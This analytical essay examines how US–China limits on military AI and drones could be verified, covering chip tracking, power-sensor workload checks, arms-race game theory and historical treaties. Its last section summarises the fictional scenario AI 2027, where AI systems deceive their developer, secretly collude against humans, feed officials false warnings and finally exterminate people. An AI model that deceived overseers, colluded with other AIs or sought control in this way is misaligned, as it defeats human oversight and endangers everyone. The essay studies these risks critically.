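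Large data centres are difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably detect sites using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Such a site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

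These figures apply to sites whose owners aren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if an owner did try, even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection, although one at the upper end would be hard to hide. Their 10-megawatt figure is based on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Power records could help verify limits, but a small data centre uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 that use more than 10 megawatts. Checking all the smaller ones would be a huge task and would expose the work of thousands of companies with no connection to the military.

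### Keeping track of chips

A registry would record each advanced AI chip when it left the factory and each later move. This is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Anyone evading the registry would have to divert chips in transit or build a secret factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly make the most advanced AI chips today.

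Chips already sold are more of a problem. Of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of large data centres covered sites holding only 15 percent of the total. Epoch wasn't trying to find every chip, and a treaty could require owners to declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten still estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough to equip a great many hidden sites.

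One way to help verify a chip's location is to send it a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, a proposal in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require American companies to build location checks into advanced AI chips, mainly to prevent smuggling.

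China distrusts tracking features in AI chips. In 2025, Nvidia faced criticism there after American lawmakers suggested tracking the chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). China's concern is reasonable because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China therefore couldn't be sure that a tracking feature did nothing else.

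Other on-chip tools would count calculations or stop a chip from working without a licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 hardware tools and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips already contain counters that measure their work, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a chip's owner can probably tamper with them. A secure counter might take 18 months to four years to develop, and would then take another four years to reach enough chips.

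### Checking what the chips are doing

Checks that don't depend on the AI chip itself could be ready sooner. Inspectors could clamp a sensor onto a chip's power cable and see whether the current matches the work the owner has declared.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a system that uses a chip's supply current to check what the chip is running. The test used one Nvidia chip, whose owner was allowed to run a finished model or leave the chip idle, but not to train a model. The system caught at least 99.9 percent of five-second samples of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

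The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to combine signals from many chips. The detector also has to learn beforehand what permitted work looks like. When the recordings used to set its alarm threshold included a small amount of training, it could later miss some hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards, and he didn't test the detector against an owner who kept adjusting the disguise to avoid detection.

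A power sensor can show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the model will help doctors or aim missiles. For that, inspectors need evidence of the calculations themselves. Harack and colleagues describe a way to provide it without handing the model to a rival:

1. Equipment on the data centre's cables records everything that goes in and out. It sends the other government a cryptographic commitment to the data, like the sealed envelope for drone logs.
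2. Inspectors later choose some of the records at random. The owner sends the matching data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the commitment, repeats part of the work and tells the inspectors only whether it followed the rules.

Random checks are effective here because a computer can do so many of them. If 1 percent of the records were false and inspectors tested 300 at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But these checks would miss secret work that never appeared in the records, so inspectors would also need sensors and a thorough search for extra cables.

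Some of the technology needed to verify limits on military AI already exists. Certain advanced chips have *confidential computing*, which protects data while it is being processed and can produce a signed statement of which program ran. But this feature was not designed to withstand a foreign intelligence agency with physical access to the chip.

Other parts of a verification system are prototypes. The British company Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic and repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Because Amodo is describing its own field, the results of those attacks will be better evidence of whether the checks work than the company's optimism.

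No complete verification system exists yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a device that would record all of a cluster's traffic, and nobody has built the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a stronger system would take one to three years of intense work.

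David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. The writer is not an expert, but the reasoning fits current verification tools, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power much more easily than they can confirm what its chips are calculating.

There is some interest on both sides in improving verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western specialists, considers checks based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and calls for joint research that both countries could trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines more than 20 methods into six layers, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once.

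Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to a secret location. Even then, monitoring data could be useful to spies. Daley warns that a record of when chips are busy might reveal how quickly a country can prepare for war, and that AI will get better at finding such clues. Governments might respond by sharing less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead their rivals to demand more access.

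### When training needs less computing power

Better training methods let developers build equally capable AI with fewer calculations, so a limit based on compute becomes less effective unless governments keep lowering it. The table shows how long a training run would take at sites of three sizes. It assumes that each H100 chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| Chips at the site | What a satellite might see | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²³ calculations |
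|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100 | A container | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

If a dangerous system takes 10²⁵ calculations to train, training it secretly within a month means hiding about 10,000 chips. If new methods cut the requirement to a hundredth of that, about 100 chips would be enough, and they could fit in a container. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The low threshold allows for more efficient training methods, but inspectors would have to find sites far smaller than satellites can pick out.

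A country that wanted to cheat could also divide the work among several small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this will become easy, so they want checks to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Running a trained model for longer can also improve its answers, so a country might gain new abilities without another training run.

Tracking chips from the factory remains useful as the threshold falls, because a small hidden site still needs chips. But tracking has to begin before large numbers of chips disappear, and it depends on a few companies continuing to dominate production. Ansari warns that the period when such tracking is possible may be ending at about the time secure counters become available.

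If inspectors discovered a banned training run only after it had finished, the owner might already have copied the model to other sites. To give useful warning, sensors would have to report during training, and governments would have to investigate alarms within days.

### Which limits would be easiest to check?

The table ranks the limits from easiest to hardest to check, assuming that both governments let inspectors in.

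| Limit | Best evidence | How a country could cheat | Secrets at risk | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drones and launchers near a rival | Satellites and short-notice visits | Hide them nearby or move them in during a crisis | Layout of bases | Exist |
| Number of large drones | Tags and declared lists | Build and store extra aircraft secretly | Size and readiness of the force | Exist |
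| Output of large drone factories | Counts at the gate | Open an undeclared plant | Production rate | Exist |
| Number of very large data centres | Satellites, power use and chip sales | Disguise or bury a site | Industrial and military capacity | Exist, but can miss hidden sites |
| What declared data centres compute | Sensors, sealed records and repeated calculations | Run work outside the records | AI models and military projects | Parts exist, others are prototypes |
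| Training at small hidden sites | Chip registries and informants | Use untracked chips or need fewer of them | Business and intelligence secrets | Mostly ideas |
| Number and range of small drones | Visits to depots and counts of warheads | Use civilian parts and workshops | Stocks of ammunition | Work only for declared sites |
| Human control of strikes | Sealed logs and wreckage | Change the software or fake an approval | Tactics, sensors and software | Ideas |
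| AI links to nuclear command | Demonstrations and intelligence | Add a hidden connection | How to block a launch order | No acceptable method |

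## Would both sides accept a verified treaty and keep it?

Neither government is likely to accept a broad treaty on military AI soon, even if inspectors could check compliance. Each would want limits on what the other does best and would worry about what inspectors might learn. They are more likely to accept a narrower treaty, but it would last only as long as each country could catch the other cheating and respond before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

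### Why arms control is so rare

Two rivals that both spend heavily on weapons may end up as evenly matched as before, so both would have saved money by agreeing to build less. Such agreements are rare, and the common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A country could remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that countries refuse because inspectors who saw enough to rule out cheating would often see enough to help plan an attack.

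Suppose a country would gain 30 by cheating unnoticed and lose 20 if its rival caught it. On average, it gains by cheating unless the chance of being caught is at least 60 percent. If inspections that thorough would also reveal the locations of its mobile missiles to the rival, the country will refuse them. It might accept weaker inspections with a 40 percent chance of catching it, but then the rival will refuse the treaty. The two sides keep arming, although both would have preferred a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, no matter how tempting cheating is.

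Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened if he could have given inspectors full access without endangering himself. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the United States had other reasons for wanting him gone, but they explain his behaviour well.

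China also has reason to be wary of inspections, because it relies on hiding its mobile missiles from a much larger American nuclear force. Inspections of missile bases would therefore be riskier for China than for the United States. The United States would have more to lose from inspections of data centres, because Chinese inspectors might learn how its best AI works.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors should be able to visit any missile-related site at any time. It later realised it couldn't accept this itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. The two countries settled for narrower inspections in the INF treaty of 1987, and the United States accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections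 as less dangerous, because they decided that their generals were mostly afraid of foreigners seeing waste and incompetence.

Better satellites also helped, because they made it possible to verify some limits without inspections. AI could improve satellite monitoring, but software that counts mobile launchers for a treaty could also find them for a first strike.

### What the Washington Naval Treaty stopped

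In November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference in Washington by proposing that the great powers stop building battleships and scrap many they already had. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty three months later. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American and British tonnage in return for limits on Pacific bases. The navies scrapped ships as promised and their governments cut spending, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute.

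The treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and newspapers could count them. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the failure to limit air forces. Airliners could become bombers, and their factories could switch to making warplanes. Inspectors might have been able to check, but Britain's navy feared they would discover how small its stocks of war materials were, and one minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Small drones are more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships.

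After the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, competition moved to the ships whose numbers it did not limit. Countries could build as many cruisers as they liked if none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches, as Costlow (2022) notes in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. Britain soon laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. The American navy, deprived of forward bases, wanted longer-range submarines and more aircraft on its carriers. A limit on large combat drones could similarly push money into small ones.

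After a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers, one in London succeeded in 1930. Japan's admirals had wanted 70 percent of America's strength in heavy cruisers but got little more than 60. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. A gunman shot him six weeks later, and he eventually died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaty then gained control of the Japanese navy.

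Japan then demanded a navy as large as the American and British ones. When the United States and Britain refused, Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year. American and British leaders made little effort to save the limits. They thought they could win a naval race, and building warships had become a way to revive the economy.

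The treaty restrained spending on the largest ships for over a decade. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains well why it covered battleships and not aircraft. The theory is less helpful in explaining why the treaty ended, since both sides could still count battleships in 1936. Japan no longer wanted the deal, and better inspections would not have changed that.

### When is it rational to race?

Two models of the race to AGI are meant to identify when a country would be better off holding back. They cover AGI and superintelligence rather than drones, but military power is a large part of what the winner is supposed to gain.

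In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. Each has an even chance of being first if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, from accidents, misuse or conflict.

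Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent. The table shows the average result for one country.

| Shared harm | Both are careful | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 |

When the shared harm is 10, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, because 74 beats 60 and 50 beats 26. Both countries accelerate and get 50, although they could have had 60 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. It occurs whenever

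(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the harm. Here it is 0.3 × 80, or 24. When the harm is 40, a country does best by matching its rival. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Abraham and colleagues also model countries that keep investing until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. With a shared harm of 10, accelerating alone is worth 14 more than being careful if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of its arriving is 10 percent a year, mutual caution is stable if it earns each country at least 1.6 more a year than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, caution has to earn at least 14 more a year. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI appears to get closer. Caution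 might not earn more at all, because a country that develops AI faster may also have better products to sell.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In its model, each country either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both countries. The variable C is the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, so a C of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

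The result depends mostly on C. At the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty, its formulas imply that two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest will both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other didn't. Pausing becomes easier if losing is less bad. For example, if the loser of a safe race still gets 30 percent of what the winner does, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

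The models differ mainly in what a country achieves by holding back alone. In RAND's model, the full harm occurs if either country accelerates, even if the careful one reaches AGI first. A country that holds back alone gives up much of its chance of winning and makes nobody safer, so racing is always the best response to racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, catastrophe happens only if a racing country wins, so a country that pauses alone might still prevent it by winning.

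This moratorium is also unusually attractive because it allows countries to build superintelligence eventually. Under its assumptions, if both countries pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. Neither country would win under a decades-long ban, and no real pause could guarantee perfect safety.

The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, and the evidence that fear of superintelligence is growing comes largely from open letters, opinion polls and safety summits. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. This doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but whether leaders accept a treaty depends on their own estimates of C, and President Trump's remark about not putting on the brakes suggests that his is low.

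Neither model includes inspections, which could change the result even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first row of the table, a cheater gets 74 only if its rival stays careful. Cheating would leave both sides with 50, less than the 60 they get by complying, but only if the rival noticed in time to accelerate too.

### Each side wants limits where it is behind

The United States leads in the most advanced AI and the chips that run it, while China leads in manufacturing, so the same limits would affect the two countries differently.

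| Limit | Who would give up more | Why it might object |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | United States | It would lose its lead in AI while China kept its factories |
| Number of drones | China | It could otherwise build far more than the United States |
| Launchers close to Taiwan | China | Its own coast would be inside the zone |
| Interceptors in orbit | United States | Golden Dome depends on them |

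Governments have often used arms control to gain an advantage. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability as the main reasons for negotiating. Maurer found that during the Cold War the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

The two governments could trade one limit for another, as Japan and the United States did in 1922 with ships and bases, but a data centre and a drone factory are harder to compare than a ship and a base. A government that expects AI to decide future wars will want its rival to give up many drones in exchange for a small cut in computing power. The rival may think that AI is overrated and offer to give up very few. Both may also hold out for better terms, a problem that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Thomas Schelling's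 work. A country that thinks its advantage is growing has a particular reason to wait.

Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that the leading country should be easier to persuade, because it would probably win anyway, while the other country's best hope is to cut corners. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both pause, it prefers a joint pause once C reaches about 0.4, but the country behind doesn't until C reaches about 2.8. Yet Xi has sounded keener on rules for AI than Trump, although China is behind. The model also assumes that a pause preserves the leader's advantage. A treaty that held both countries to the same amount of computing power would remove much of that advantage, so Washington would object. Freezing both at their current levels would instead make China's disadvantage permanent.

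### Could the United States trade its chip controls?

China wants the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips, so lifting them is an obvious concession to offer in treaty negotiations. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that the controls can stop China from reaching rough parity in AI. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite them. If they are right, the United States would give up less by lifting the controls than many American officials think.

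Trump has already shown that US controls on chip exports are negotiable. In December 2025, he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Such sales bring in money but use up a concession that Washington could have traded for limits on Chinese weapons.

A trade would be hard to enforce. China could keep the chips and leave the treaty once they arrived, or the United States could stop deliveries once China had cut its drone production. Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that rewards work best when the benefits continue but depend on good behaviour. The United States could send chips in yearly instalments, and only to data centres that inspectors could monitor.

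That would give China a reason to comply only while it needed American chips. The controls have encouraged China to develop its own, which would reduce the value of the offer and might make Chinese computing power harder to track. The United States may therefore have more bargaining power now than it will in a few years, but its government currently sees little reason to negotiate.

### Russia, Taiwan and everyone else

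A treaty on the largest AI training runs could start with the United States and China, whose companies own most of the necessary computing power. Both governments would still have to stop their companies from moving the work abroad. Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between Washington and Beijing would not be enough for military AI more broadly, since other countries and private companies also have significant capabilities. They propose a cartel whose members would make the rules and deny technology to countries that refused to follow them.

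Drones would be harder to limit if Russia stayed out of the treaty, because it makes them in huge numbers and China could pay it to store or build more. The United States could do the same with Japan or South Korea. Russia also has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, so Washington would be reluctant to accept limits on missile defence or nuclear forces that applied only to itself and China.

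Taiwan is the most awkward case. Its drones could sink a Chinese invasion fleet, so China would want a treaty to count them. But China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a country and would not want it to sign one. If the treaty left Taiwan out, the United States could give it the drones that American forces were no longer allowed to keep. Counting Taiwan's drones towards the American limit could leave the island too weak to defend itself.

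Each country would also look at the other's record. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies agreement on observation flights in 2020. It had accused Russia of breaking the INF treaty, but international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits in the nuclear deal. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the next president would honour a deal on AI.

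China has broken fewer arms treaties partly because it has joined fewer. It is a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections, but it has never accepted a negotiated cap on its nuclear arsenal. Its missiles in the Spratly Islands also make Americans doubt Xi's promises. Russia's record is even worse. It suspended its part in New START's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

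Changes of leadership can destroy agreements, but Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, including a change of leader, can also make arms control between enemies possible. Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor might see the bargain differently, although the two countries' strengths may also have changed by then.

### Could the victim respond in time?

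*Breakout* means leaving or cheating on an agreement and gaining a decisive lead before others can respond. A treaty is stable against it if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose it takes two months to discover a violation and another three to respond, five in all. If a cheater needs six months to gain a decisive lead, its rival can respond with a month to spare, so cheating is pointless. If the cheater needs only three months, it gains that lead two months before the response takes effect, and the same treaty and inspectors are useless.

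Responding to a violation can take longer than expected, because a government has to agree that it happened and decide what to do. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF treaty in 2014 but didn't leave until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps following agreements after its opponents have stopped. The INF case partly supports this, but the Russian missile did not threaten to give Russia a decisive lead. The United States might respond faster to a violation that did.

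A country could keep spare factories and chips ready so it could respond faster if its rival cheated, but the rival would see that reserve as preparation for a breakout. If idle factories let a country respond in one month instead of three, they could also let it cheat two months sooner.

Negotiators might do better to make breakout slower. Countries could dismantle banned equipment instead of storing it, and could set limits low enough to save money but high enough that a small hidden stock makes little difference. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. Ten hidden weapons add a tenth to an arsenal of a hundred, but they give a country a monopoly if its rival has none. Similarly, hiding 5,000 drones would matter much less under a limit of 100,000 than under a total ban.

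Technical progress could make a safe treaty unsafe. Suppose detection and response together take five months, and breakout takes 20 months when the treaty begins. If better AI and faster factories halve the breakout time every year, it falls to ten months after one year and five after two, which leaves no margin. To prevent this, the two governments would have to keep tightening the limits or speeding up their inspections.

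Nobody can say how long breakout would take for AGI, because nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. If Fearon is right that AGI can't remove the danger of nuclear retaliation, even a long lead might not be decisive. In that case, a treaty would be fairly stable, but both countries would also have less reason to race.

### A fictional treaty enforced by AI

Some people hope that AI itself could enforce an agreement. The best-known description of how this might happen, and how it might go wrong, is *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. They describe it as a prediction of one possible future, not a recommendation. It has two endings. In one, an American company slows down after finding signs that its AI is deceiving it, and in the other, the company keeps racing.

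In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in autumn 2027. OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. Its goals differ from those the company tried to give it, and safety researchers find evidence that it is working against the company. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because DeepCent is so close behind.

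Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China's leader now fears both American power and AI that nobody can control, and he offers large concessions in return for a pause. The company's leaders ask the American president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues.

By 2028, most senior officials in Washington rely on Agent-5 for advice. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build terrifying weapons and prepare a nuclear first strike. Chinese AIs give Beijing the same warning about the United States. Each military drops its objections to letting machines act without human approval and gives its AI more control over weapons. The American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

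The warnings also justify an enormous industrial build-up. Both governments create special zones where AI plans the factories and most regulations don't apply. Human workers build the first factories under AI direction, and robots increasingly take over. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month. Some of the output is weapons, but most goes into building more factories.

In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs help negotiate peace. The two governments agree to replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The old AIs design it together. International monitors watch as the United States replaces the chips that ran Agent-5. For a while, most diseases can be cured and poverty ends. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Drones hunt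 down the survivors, and its factories spread through the solar system.

### How the enforcement is supposed to work

According to the scenario, a version of this treaty could work if people knew how to control superintelligent AI. The two countries would jointly design an AI that always obeyed the treaty, then replace their existing AIs with it in stages, at the same pace. Each would watch the other's replacements.

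Suppose that each country's AI systems and the machines they run have a strength of 100, and that one country breaks the treaty after both have replaced 30 percent with treaty-bound systems. It would control only 70 and would face the other country's full 100 plus the 30 of its own that obey the treaty, so it would be outmatched by 130 to 70. After 80 percent, it would be outmatched by 180 to 20. Keeping hidden data centres would also become riskier, because the country's own treaty-bound AI would look for them and report them.

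The early stages offer much less protection. When only 5 percent has been replaced, the cheater has 95 against 105, and a surprise attack could easily close that gap. Each country would also have reason to delay its own replacements while the other went ahead. The calculation assumes that military strength depends on how many systems each AI controls, but a few nuclear weapons outside the AIs' control could matter more than all the rest.

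In the story, the replacement works and neither government cheats. The deal fails because the AIs that designed Consensus-1 gave it their own goals. Monitors can see which chips the United States has replaced, but no human can tell what Consensus-1 will do once it has no rival. By then, the officials who might have checked are getting advice from the same AIs that designed it.

For such a treaty to work, people would need a reliable way to give a superintelligent AI a particular goal and confirm that the AI had adopted it. According to the scenario, this is impossible today. Each government would also need its own way to inspect the design, using people and tools that the old AIs had not influenced. If each relied on its own superintelligence for the inspection, two AIs with a shared interest could deceive both governments.

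The governments would also have to write down what they wanted the AI to enforce. Diplomats can leave Taiwan's status vague, but an AI that controls both militaries needs instructions for what to do if Taiwan declares independence. Japan was able to leave the naval treaties in 1936, but a country that changed its mind about this treaty might have no way out, so its leaders would have to be very sure of the terms before the first replacement. Other nuclear powers would need to join or accept that the new AI could defend itself against them.

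Even if all this were possible, the treaty could begin only after both countries had superintelligence. It might then end an arms race between them, but it couldn't help them avoid the race to build superintelligence.

The false warnings are the more immediate danger in the story because they don't require an AI with secret goals. An ordinary chatbot error nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship in 2026. If both militaries relied on AI to judge whether the other was keeping a treaty, similar mistakes could persuade each that the other had broken it.
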